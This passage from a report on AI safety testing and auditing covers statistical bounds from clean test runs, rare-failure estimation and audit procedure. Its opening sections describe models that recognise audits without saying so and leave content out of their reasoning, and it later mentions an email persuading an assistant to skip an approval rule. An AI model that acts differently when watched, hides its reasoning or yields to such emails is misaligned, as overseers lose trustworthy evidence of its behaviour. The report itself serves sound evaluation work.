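Longer audits, with up to 235 turns instead of 30, turned up more worrying behaviour than critique refinement did with a similar amount of computing power, but the conversations were less realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues consider longer audits the better choice for finding as many failures as possible, as long as models rarely adapt their behaviour to tests. Once testers suspect that a model does adapt, it becomes worth spending the computing power on realism instead.

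### When the model says nothing

A tester can refine a scenario until the target stops mentioning tests, but the target may still recognise the test, so checking only what it writes can mislead testers. In an experiment with 11 rounds of criticism per move, Opus 4.7's average score for stated awareness fell from 19% of the scale to under 1%, but the model could still pick out the audit in 89% of comparisons.

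Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how a model reaches its decisions. UK AISI has tracked this in its pre-release tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that recent models can solve harder problems without writing out any working. It also reports that they are better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. Because the institute explicitly instructed the models to do this, its results don't show how often they do it unprompted.

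The main alternative is to read the model's internals. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to them so that they can also adjust them during a test, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. If testers suppress a model's internal representation of being in a test and its behaviour gets worse, they have an estimate of s − u. The estimate is imperfect because adjusting internals can change other things too, as the false confessions in AuditBench showed.

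A fair comparison holds the scenario constant and changes only whether the model believes it is being tested. Sorting transcripts by whether the model mentioned a test is a poor substitute, because models are more likely to become suspicious in the most extreme scenarios, where they might behave differently anyway.

Most outside evaluators can't see a model's internals. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives evaluation awareness as one reason why testing only the finished model from outside is not enough. Anthropic can see its own models' internals, but its *Risk Report* (2026) still lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

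The finance team has a simpler option than any AI developer, because it cares about only one task in one mailbox. It can put forged invoices in the assistant's real mail, among messages from real suppliers and under the real director's name, and have the payment service silently intercept any transfer to the accounts on those invoices. The assistant's surroundings then give it hardly any sign of a test, and a real criminal's forgery would arouse the same suspicion as the team's. The payment service has to return the same confirmation as it would for a genuine payment, or the assistant could learn to recognise the test from the receipt.

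## What a clean set of tests can and cannot establish

Suppose the testers run the payment assistant 3,000 times and it never sends money to an unapproved account. They can rule out a high failure rate, but they can't conclude that the assistant will never fail. The upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate that the results don't rule out at a chosen level of confidence.

### From no failures to an upper bound

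If the assistant fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, testers reject every value of p that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The bound is the value at which that chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

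| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this still allows, at 10 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | about 582,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | about 99,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | about 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | about 1,000 |

3,000 clean runs support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A popular product could have a rate that low and still fail 10,000 times a day. The true rate could also be zero. A single failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the upper bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

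The 95% means that an assistant with a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 would fail at least once in more than 95% of such test campaigns. It does not mean that the assistant's failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 1 in 1,000. The 95% figure no longer holds if the testers repeat the campaign until they get a clean one. It is also doubtful if they fix the assistant after a failure and rerun the same scenarios, because the fix may work only on those.

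*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that translates plain-language requirements into a formal engineering language and corrects its output until a checker accepts it. The first attempt passed in 309 of 604 cases, and all 604 passed after correction. The paper reports an upper bound of 0.495% on the failure rate and limits this claim to prompts like those in the test. Each case pairs a prompt with a model, so the 604 cases may not be fully independent.

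How much a clean result should change anyone's mind depends on how common the failure would be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two possible failure rates for a model, one half the other, after 520 prompts without a failure. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. For 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3, and for 0.01% and 0.005% it is 1.03. Kaur is partly defending benchmarks against critics who consider them worthless, and the defence is fair for common failures, but 520 clean results provide almost no evidence about rare ones.

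### 275 million miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

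That is the best case, because it assumes perfect driving. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths. That would take the same fleet about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars cause no more injuries than human drivers do.

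The safer driverless cars become, the harder it is to measure how safe they are. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) acknowledges that accurate measurement could be impossible until a great many of the cars are on the road.

Software is easier to test in large numbers, because testers can run a thousand copies of the payment assistant at once and a failed test kills no one. Even 300,000 runs may be affordable. But the formula requires the runs to be independent and drawn from the conditions of real use, and extra computing power does not ensure either.

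### Ten wordings of the same invoice

A team that wants 3,000 tests will probably write 300 scenarios and have a language model produce ten wordings of each. If the assistant handles one wording correctly, it will probably handle the other nine, so those nine add less information than nine new scenarios would.

Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two wordings of one scenario are no more alike in their results than any other two runs, and 1 if they always have the same result. The standard correction is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to a 1965 work on surveys by Kish. For groups of m runs, it is

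1 + ρ(m − 1).

With ten wordings per group and a correlation of 0.5 within groups, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. The 3,000 runs are then equivalent to about 3,000 / 5.5 = 545 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.55%, or about 1 in 180. With a correlation of 1, each group counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out, so the team has 300 observations and a bound of about 1%.

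Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the formula gives only a rough approximation, and recommends a model that lets the failure rate vary between groups. If the rates follow a beta distribution, as is usually assumed, the bound in this example is about 0.34%. That is below 0.55% but still more than three times the original figure.

Testers cannot estimate ρ from a clean result, because there are no failures to check for clustering. They have to estimate it from an earlier version that did fail, or use the conservative count of 300.

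Correlations can be very high in practice. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, derives about 45 questions from each rule. Across 30 models, the average correlation between questions from the same rule was about 0.9. This gave a design effect of about 40, so thousands of questions were equivalent to about 130 independent ones. At a typical score of 75%, accounting for this correlation increased the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and the differences between the closest of the top models were no longer statistically significant.

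Rewording is still worth doing because it occasionally changes the result greatly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model write 25 harmless rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. They estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer one wording of a request about spreading xenophobia harmfully less than once in a million attempts, and another wording 19% of the time. Phi-4 is an old, small model, but testers of newer models have no reason to assume that ten wordings are enough. Rewording helps testers find failures, but when every version passes, the extra passes add little evidence of safety.

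Test results also depend on how many times each prompt is repeated. Angell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took its single most likely answer. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A report should therefore state whether it counts prompts or answers. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, which listed four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The company had sampled five answers to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, which is the number that matters to users because they receive individual answers.

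Independence can also fail when an agent has memory. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the usual calculations assume the system resets between tasks, while an agent with memory carries something over from one task to the next. If the payment assistant remembers past approvals, it may start to treat a supplier as trusted after fifty routine invoices. Three thousand runs that each start with an empty memory would not test for this.

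### The invoices nobody tested

Suppose the 3,000 runs are independent and perfectly represent 99% of the invoices the company receives. The other 1% are in languages or formats that no test included. The overall failure rate is then

0.99 × (failure rate on tested kinds) + 0.01 × (failure rate on untested kinds).

The tests put an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate in the tested 99% of uses, but nothing limits the rate in the untested 1%, where it could be 100%. The overall bound is therefore about 1.1%, and more tests of the same kind can't bring it below 1%. At 10 million uses a day, the untested part amounts to 100,000 uses.

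Kaur makes the same point more generally. A clean result on one set of inputs puts no limit on failures over another set without an assumption that links the two. In this case, the team might assume that the assistant fails on at most 5% of the unfamiliar invoices, which would lower the bound to about 0.15%. But the bound would then depend mostly on the 5% figure, so the team should state and defend that assumption.

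It is better to avoid relying on an assumption. The team can test a sample of the unfamiliar invoices, or have the software send every invoice in an unknown language or format to a person. The second option needs a filter that reliably recognises such invoices, and the team can test that filter separately. The team also has to check the 1% figure, since it is an estimate too. By the formula above, finding no unfamiliar invoices in a random sample of 300 shows only that they make up less than about 1% of the total.

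The gap is much larger for general-purpose models. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages that people had sent to chatbots. By two measures of similarity in wording and meaning, prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real messages. The comparison covers only ordinary use, so the test sets might still resemble what real attackers write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

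### Hard cases and ordinary ones

Like the elicitation rates discussed earlier, a failure rate on difficult scenarios does not measure how often a system fails in use. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the risk in a single scenario from the average risk to society. To calculate the average risk from the risks in single scenarios, testers need exposure weights, the shares of real use that fall into each group of scenarios. They multiply each group's failure rate by its share and add the results.

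The earlier example had one forged invoice in 5,000, of which the assistant paid 30%. Here it is again with two more groups.

| Group | Share of invoices | Failure rate in tests | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoices | 99% | 0.01% | 0.0099% |
| Genuine changes of bank details | 0.98% | 1% | 0.0098% |
| Forged invoices | 0.02% | 30% | 0.0060% |
| All invoices | 100% | | 0.0257% |

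A team that ran each group equally often would measure an average failure rate of 10.3%, about 400 times the rate in use. The share of each group in use can also change. If criminals learn about the assistant and send ten times as many forgeries, the overall rate triples to about 0.08%, although the assistant has not changed.

The first row is the hardest to establish. If the team runs 1,000 ordinary invoices without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate for that group is 0.3%. Weighted by the group's 99% share, this adds almost 0.3% to the overall bound, more than ten times the total in the table. A team that spends nearly all its effort on forgeries will therefore have a weak bound on the overall rate, however much it learns about forgeries. Without a rule for ranking emails by difficulty, the team can only guess that an assistant that resists forgeries will also handle ordinary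 invoices, since language models sometimes fail on easy tasks after succeeding on hard ones.

### When to stop, and which bugs are worth finding

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the car industry has adopted scenario testing without answering some basic questions. Engineers have no sound rule for when to stop testing, and they don't know how much risk remains when they do. They also can't be sure that the bugs they find are the ones that matter, or that simulator results hold on the road.

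Many teams stop testing when they reach a coverage target, but Zhao and colleagues object that coverage does not translate into a failure rate. For example, Arab and colleagues report full coverage for the swerving car, yet its steering strategies avoided only 81% of collisions, and coverage would have been the same if they had avoided none. The 81% may still be a good result for an emergency manoeuvre, since the average impact speed was also about half that of braking alone.

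Zhao and colleagues recommend that engineers stop when the remaining risk is low enough to accept. Engineers therefore have to estimate that risk, which requires knowing how often each kind of situation occurs in use.

The same information shows which bugs are worth fixing. Zhao and colleagues cite a 1980 study by E. Adams of large IBM software systems, in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", meaning that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing one bug that appears every five years prevents as many failures as fixing a thousand of these. Finding and fixing hundreds of bugs may therefore make a system hardly any safer.

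Adams's measure counts years of operation, however, and popular software accumulates them quickly. If 5,000 companies use the same payment assistant, a 5,000-year bug will appear about once a year among them. A bug that rare is still worth fixing if it empties a company's account.

Zhao and colleagues also compare scenario testing with random testing, in which testers draw cases in proportion to how often they occur in real use. They assume a system with a single bug that testers fix if they find it. If the bug causes a failure in a share q of real use, t random tests miss it with probability (1 − q)^t. For scenario tests, the probability of missing it depends on how many tests fall into the group of situations where the bug appears.

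Suppose a team has 10,000 tests and 100 groups of scenarios, and a bug affects 1% of cases in only one group. Scenario testing gives each group 100 tests, so it finds the bug with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The probability that random testing finds it depends on how common that group is in real use.

| Share of real use in the affected group | Chance that scenario testing finds the bug | Chance that random testing finds it |
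|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 63% | 1% |
| 1% | 63% | 63% |
| 20% | 63% | almost 100% |

Scenario testing works better than random testing when the affected group is rarer than the average group, and worse when it is more common. A team that does not know where its bugs are has good reason to do both, and the random tests also provide an estimate of the failure rate in use.

### When the simulator is wrong

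All these calculations depend on the tests being representative of real use. For the payment assistant, the simulated payment service, emails and approver must behave like the real ones, and the assistant must not act differently because it suspects it is being tested.

Zhao and colleagues propose checking a simulator by comparing failure rates in simulated and real scenarios. In their invented example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 real scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. The engineers want to be 95% confident that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points. They can be only 83% confident, so the simulator fails the check. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the confidence to 91%, which is still too low. After the engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs, or 2.9%, and passes.

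They then run 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and get a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. That narrow interval would badly mislead a reader who saw it alone, because it applies only to the simulator. The check established agreement only to within two percentage points, so the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 5%.

The check also works poorly for rare failures, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. If the assistant makes no bad payments in 500 real cases and none in 2,000 simulated ones, the rates match, but they would probably match even if the simulator left out whatever causes the failures. Equal rates can also come from different failures. Engineers therefore need other reasons to trust a simulator, such as evidence about how its developers built it. For the assistant, the team could replay a few hundred past timeouts and rejected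 payments and check that the simulated service responds as the bank's did.

Nobody has found a full substitute for real use. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing the road testing that car makers need. Several were promising, but all had gaps or other serious weaknesses, and none could replace road testing entirely.

### Failures that random sampling would almost never find

The argument for random testing is mostly that it estimates how often a system fails, which is a poor guide when one failure can be a disaster. In the invoice example, 0.006% of all invoices lead to a payment to a criminal, so a team that drew invoices at random would need about 50,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing one such payment. If the team forged the invoices itself, it would need only nine for the same chance.

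A sensible team would choose the targeted tests over the 50,000, because it doesn't need to know the exact failure rate to see that an assistant that pays 30% of forged invoices needs fixing. Targeted tests are also the only practical way to study events the company hopes will never happen, such as a takeover of the finance director's email account.

Targeted tests are hard to interpret when they find nothing, or when someone wants to estimate a failure rate from them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an optimised search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss others by searching in the wrong place. Several statistical methods try to combine the efficiency of a targeted search with a reliable estimate of the failure rate.

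### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means testing the dangerous cases more often than they occur and then correcting for it. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an explanation by a company that certifies ships and industrial systems, sets out the steps. Testers find the region where failures seem likely, draw many of their tests from it, and give each result a weight:

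weight = (probability of the case in real use) / (probability of the case in the tests).

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed tests, divided by the number of tests.

Suppose the team tests the system on 1,000 forged invoices and 1,000 ordinary ones. Forgeries make up 1 in 5,000 real invoices but half of the tests, so each forged invoice has a weight of (1/5,000) / (1/2) = 0.0004. If the system fails on 300 forged invoices and no ordinary ones, its estimated failure rate on real invoices is 300 × 0.0004 / 2,000 = 0.006%. With random sampling, the team would need 5 million real invoices, on average, to see 300 such failures.

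The estimate is fragile, though. Each ordinary invoice has a weight of about 2, so one failure among them would add 0.1%, more than all 300 forgeries combined. Since 1,000 clean ordinary runs can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, the overall bound has hardly changed. The team has precisely measured the danger it knew about but learned little about the rest. DNV therefore recommends always including some ordinary cases, to protect the estimate in case the testers have misjudged where the danger lies.

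The saving depends on how concentrated the failures are. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested small language models on about 100,000 variations of each of several school mathematics problems, changing the names and numbers. On one problem about juggling balls, about 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. Kim and colleagues used an algorithm that learns where failures occur and draws more tests from there.

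In the best case, this reduced the number of tests by a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single problem, with the majority of 16 attempts taken as the answer each time. With the majority of four attempts, more of the failures were random errors, and the saving on the same problem almost disappeared. Most savings in the study were more than twofold, which is useful but not dramatic. Kim and colleagues calculate that plain sampling takes about 10 million tests to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate.

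Angell and colleagues apply the idea to a model's answers instead of its inputs. They adjust the model's internals to make a less safe version, draw answers from that version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model is to give it. With a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, this matched the results of plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so most outside testers can't use it on a commercial model. Angell and colleagues tested it on single questions and answers, not on long tasks with tools.

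### Climbing towards rare failures, and extrapolating beyond them

Another method estimates the rate of a rare failure in steps. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers, which waste computing power. They started with 1,000 prompts and kept the 10% that produced the longest answers. From those they generated new prompts whose answers were at least as long, kept the top 10% again, and continued until they reached the target length.

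For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the target was an answer of 6,000 tokens (pieces of text). The method took three steps, each contributing a factor of 0.1, and 23.3% of the last set of prompts reached the target. The estimated probability of an answer that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.0233%. The method used 3,700 prompts. If the researchers had drawn 3,700 prompts at random, they would have expected fewer than one answer of that length.

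The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it needs a measure of how close each attempt came to failing. Answer length provides such a measure, but a payment to a criminal might not, unless the testers can grade the steps towards it, such as drafting the transfer and then scheduling it. Eshra and colleagues also tested strings of words chosen by a formula from the vocabulary of a small helper model, and they stress that the results are not estimates of failure in use. For one Nvidia model, the rate of overlong answers was 54.5% with one source of prompts and 0.93% with another. Because rates can depend this much on the prompts, any failure rate reported without a description of its inputs is doubtful as an estimate of failure in use.

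Jones and colleagues forecast failures that are too rare to appear in the tests. They estimate, for each prompt, the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but a few are larger, and the largest grows in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. The researchers convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the researchers fit a line to the top ten and extend it to a much larger number of prompts.

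Tests of this method used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast how dangerous the worst of up to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, used for comparison, was too low 72% of the time. These are good forecasts for something nobody has observed, but a factor of ten is a wide margin if the forecast is meant to justify a release.

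Extrapolation fails when real use differs from the test prompts, when attackers adapt, or when ten points are too few to show the shape of the curve. It also can't predict a failure that has no milder forms. If a model misbehaves only when an email contains one particular phrase, a sample without that phrase will show no trend towards the failure.

Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when each prompt is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If every prompt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer from 500,000 prompts is more than 99%.

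### Updates, attackers and many small acts

A bound applies only to the version that was tested. Zhao and colleagues point out that the usual statistics assume a constant failure rate, which a software update can change. This is a bigger problem for AI products than for most machines, because a vendor may replace the model every few months and the company may edit the assistant's instructions every week. The team can't combine 3,000 clean runs from March with 3,000 from June unless it can show that nothing relevant changed in between. Adding a tool may matter more than replacing the model, since an assistant that can now edit the supplier register has new ways to fail.

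A low failure rate gives less protection against attackers, because they can keep trying. After 3,000 clean tests with forged emails, the upper bound on the failure rate is still high enough that, at that rate, a criminal who sent 3,000 more would have a 95% chance of getting at least one payment. Once an email has worked, the criminal can also send it to every other company that uses the assistant.

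Testing against attackers also requires a different way of counting trials. If an expert sends a hundred emails and adapts each to the previous reply, Kaur counts that as one trial, because the attempts depend on each other. A single campaign can still be strong evidence. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of (1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.9) = 9. A tester using a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 or more without a failure to get as much evidence, if unsafe systems fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%.

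However, if the campaign would succeed against 85% of acceptable systems, its failure changes the odds that the system is acceptable by a factor of only 1.5. Trying the method on a system with a known weakness is therefore not enough. Kaur also wants an estimate of how often the method succeeds against acceptable systems, which is hard to get because people rarely agree on which systems are acceptable.

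Finally, some harms don't show up as a failure in any single run. Suppose a thousand companies use assistants that delay payments by a few days to keep cash in the bank. Each delay is legal and minor, and each assistant passes its tests. But a supplier that sells to several hundred of these companies may run out of money. Running more tests on each assistant alone won't reveal the problem. Testers would have to simulate many agents together and judge the outcome for the whole group, and they don't know which groups agents will form in use.

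### What a test report may claim

Developers rarely publish enough to support a statistical claim. In a preliminary review of nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of failures and the exact number of tests for a harmful behaviour, and none that described how the tests were related. A company already has most of these numbers when it finishes testing, so publishing them would take very little work.

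For some severe and very rare harms, Kaur wants the company to admit that it can't afford to run enough tests for clean results to establish safety, and to name the other evidence it relies on. The table applies the same principle to the payment assistant.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "The assistant can fail in this way." | One transcript with the log of its actions, and enough detail for others to repeat the test. |
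| "We saw no failures in 3,000 runs." | The list of scenarios, the exact version and settings, and a check that the scoring catches known failures. |
| "On this set of scenarios, the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000." | About 3,000 independent clean runs drawn at random from the set, or more if the scenarios resemble each other. |
| "In use, the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000." | All of the above, plus the share of real use in each group of scenarios, a limit on failures in untested conditions, and evidence that the tests behave like the real environment. |
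| "The new version fails half as often as the old one." | The same scenarios for both versions. If the old rate is 1%, Kaur's calculation requires about 3,700 independent prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. |
| "This failure occurs about once in 100,000 uses." | Importance sampling or extrapolation from a stated set of inputs, with a check against plain sampling where failures are common enough to count. |
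| "A determined attacker is unlikely to succeed." | Several independent campaigns by methods that succeed against a system with a known weakness, and a limit on how often a real attacker can try. |
| "Many assistants acting together will not cause this harm." | Simulations of the whole group with a rule for judging the joint outcome, and monitoring after release. |
| "The assistant cannot pay an account that nobody has approved." | Proof that the payment service itself blocks such payments, including an inspection of its permissions and code. Clean test runs are not enough. |

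## Planning and carrying out a system audit

To show that the payment assistant cannot pay an unapproved account, auditors have to find the rule in the payment service that blocks such payments and check that nothing bypasses it. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a combination of verification and evaluation. Auditors verify whether a particular claim is true, and they evaluate the system and the company's practices against a standard. A company can pass verification but fail evaluation. For example, its claim that an employee approves every new account may be true, but if the same employee can also add accounts to the supplier register, the arrangement breaks an ordinary accounting rule.

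### Claims, boundary and access

Nobody can check a vendor's promise that "a human stays in control" of the assistant, so the auditor first turns it into claims that could prove false, such as "the payment service rejects any transfer to an account without a recorded approval" and "only two people can switch this rule off". The auditor and the company also write down the standard for judging the system, which here could be the company's payment policy plus the rule that nobody may both add an account and approve it. If they leave this until later, the company will already know the result when it argues about the standard.

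Next they set the audit's boundary. An audit of an AI developer should cover its models and safeguards, its own use of models before release, its security and how it makes decisions. For the payment assistant, the boundary should include the supplier register and everyone who can change it, as well as the assistant itself, because the assistant takes bank details from the register. If a dozen people can edit the register through an old administration page, a criminal could change those details without fooling the assistant.

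The auditor and the company should agree on access in writing before the audit starts. Brundage and colleagues want the agreement to specify what the auditors may examine, how they may use and store it, and how to settle disputes quickly. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. They also want to stop the company from watching or influencing the tests, since it could otherwise prepare for them. The payment assistant's auditor would need the payment service's code and settings, the full approval log, a copy of the system with the same permissions as the real one, and private conversations with the people who use it.

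### Gathering the evidence

Auditors can compare documented procedures with logs of what happened, and staff can often explain the differences in interviews. For example, if the policy requires careful approval and the log shows approvals two seconds apart, the approver may explain that 60 requests arrive together on Friday afternoon. METR (2025) used similar kinds of non-public evidence in its review of an Anthropic risk report: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

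Auditors have traditionally checked a sample of records because they couldn't read all of them. Suppose 14 of last year's 50,000 payments went out without an approval. A random sample of 300 payments has only about an 8% chance of including any of the 14. A short program can find them all by comparing every payment with the approval log. The auditor should therefore use sampling only for evidence that a person has to read, such as email threads. The auditor should also compare the log with the bank's statements, because a payment that bypassed the assistant may not be in the log.

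Then the auditor reruns some of the company's tests, which the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation. The auditor should choose which tests to rerun, because the company may otherwise offer only its best ones. A different result doesn't necessarily mean the company was dishonest. If the company reported three failures in 50 runs of the forged-invoice scenario and the auditor finds nine in another 50, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in eight even if the true failure rate were the same. The auditor should therefore run the scenario a few hundred more times before accusing the company of dishonesty.

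The auditor also adds new tests, because rerunning the company's tests would leave the same gaps. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own measures and criteria instead of only confirming those the company selected.

Finally, the auditor checks the safeguards directly. In the copy of the system, the auditor uses the assistant's credentials to ask the payment service for a transfer to an unapproved account. If the transfer goes through, the approval rule exists only in the assistant's instructions, and someone might persuade the assistant by email to ignore it. The auditor can also switch off the safeguards one at a time to see which of them stops the payment. An AI developer's auditors also have to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use.

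### Corrections and the report

Before publication, the company can correct factual errors in the draft. If the draft lists 14 payments made without approval and the company produces signed paper forms for five of them, the auditor changes the number to nine. The company is not allowed to change the auditor's opinion of how serious those nine are.

Companies also tend to fix problems during this period, which is good but can make a report misleading. Brundage and colleagues give mostly favourable conclusions as examples because they expect companies to fix problems before the auditors publish. A reader who sees only the final state can't tell a careful company from one that relied on the auditor to find its problems, so the report should list both what the auditor found and what the company has since fixed.

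The report on the payment assistant could be quite short:

| Part of the report | Payment assistant |
|---|---|
| Scope | The assistant in the accounts office, the supplier register and the payment service. The treasury team's copy was out of scope. |
| Findings | The payment service rejects transfers to unapproved accounts. Staff used an emergency override nine times last year with no approval on record. |
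| Confidence | High for the rejection rule, which the auditor tested and read in the code. Lower for the list of people who can use the override, which came from the company. |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or as soon as the vendor changes the model, the company adds a tool or raises the payment limit, or anyone changes who can use the override. |

The last row matters because an accurate conclusion can be out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want conclusions to lapse automatically when an assumption behind them stops being true. They would check things more often the faster they change, with a deep review of management and safety culture once or twice a year, a further review after each major release or incident, and automated monitoring of the settings that change daily.

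### Internal audit

Companies can follow much of this procedure with their own staff. The usual starting point is *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), in which Raji, Smart and colleagues adapted auditing practices from industries such as aerospace and finance to AI. Their process has five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors ask what the system is for and whom it could harm.
2. Mapping: they work out who is building the system and who will be affected, and start a list of ways it could fail.
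3. Artifact collection: they gather the documents that the product team should have written along the way, such as descriptions of the training data and the model's intended uses. A missing document is itself a finding.
4. Testing: they try to make the system fail and rank the risks.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree on a plan for reducing the risks.

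The process runs alongside development, so the auditors can still change the product. If they learn in the mapping stage that the payment assistant will read email from strangers, the team can redesign it so that the part that reads email can't make payments. An outside auditor who arrives a week before launch will probably only be able to get a warning label added.

Internal auditors lose much of this advantage if they report to the manager responsible for the launch, who can narrow the scope, ask for an early sign-off or withhold a finding. Brundage and colleagues describe such pressure on safety teams at AI developers, and the Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the regulator reported it too. Many banks and listed companies therefore have the head of internal audit report to a committee of the board, which also has a say in that person's appointment, pay and dismissal. The board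 can still ignore findings reported this way, but it can't later claim that it wasn't told about them.

Reporting to the board doesn't make internal auditors independent of the company. Directors also want the product to sell, and internal auditors usually can't publish what they find.

Internal auditors see things that outsiders would not know to ask about, such as an abandoned training run, a near miss mentioned in a chat message, or an engineer whose objection was overruled. Outsiders are better at noticing what everyone in the company has stopped questioning. Those who work with several developers can also tell when a practice that one company considers normal is unusually weak. According to Brundage and colleagues, tests by British and American government institutes before release have found problems that the developers had missed, and the developers then fixed them.

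### Four kinds of risk and the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed proposal for outside audits of leading AI developers. Brundage and colleagues want these audits to cover four kinds of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud or the development of biological weapons
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent that permanently deletes important files
- failures of information security, including theft of a model or of customers' data
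- harms that emerge from the way people and AI systems interact, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm

They checked the list against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm. This is reassuring about past harms, but the database can't show whether the list is complete for disasters that have not happened yet.

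The list deliberately leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. The choice of risks affects whom an audit protects. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of assessments could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' policies fully covered information security but only partly covered the other three areas. An audit that checks a developer only against its own policies will therefore have the same gaps.

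For each kind of risk, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole. They describe four ways in which an audit can be right about the thing it examined and wrong about the company:

| Mistake | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Auditing only the most visible system | The public chatbot is well controlled, but an internal research model has broader permissions and fewer safeguards. |
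| Missing later changes | The model stays the same, but the company relaxes a filter or connects a new tool after the audit. |
| Assuming that safe parts make a safe whole | The model refuses harmful requests in a chat, but an agent built on it completes the same job through a series of harmless-looking steps. |
| Checking security in the wrong place | The public service is secure, but thieves can copy the model from a poorly protected training system and run it without safeguards. |

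Auditors look at the models and software, the computing hardware and the way the company is governed. They check the hardware because training a large model takes a great deal of computing power. If the company can't account for a large share of its chips' time, it may have a model that the auditors have not seen.

### Four levels of assurance

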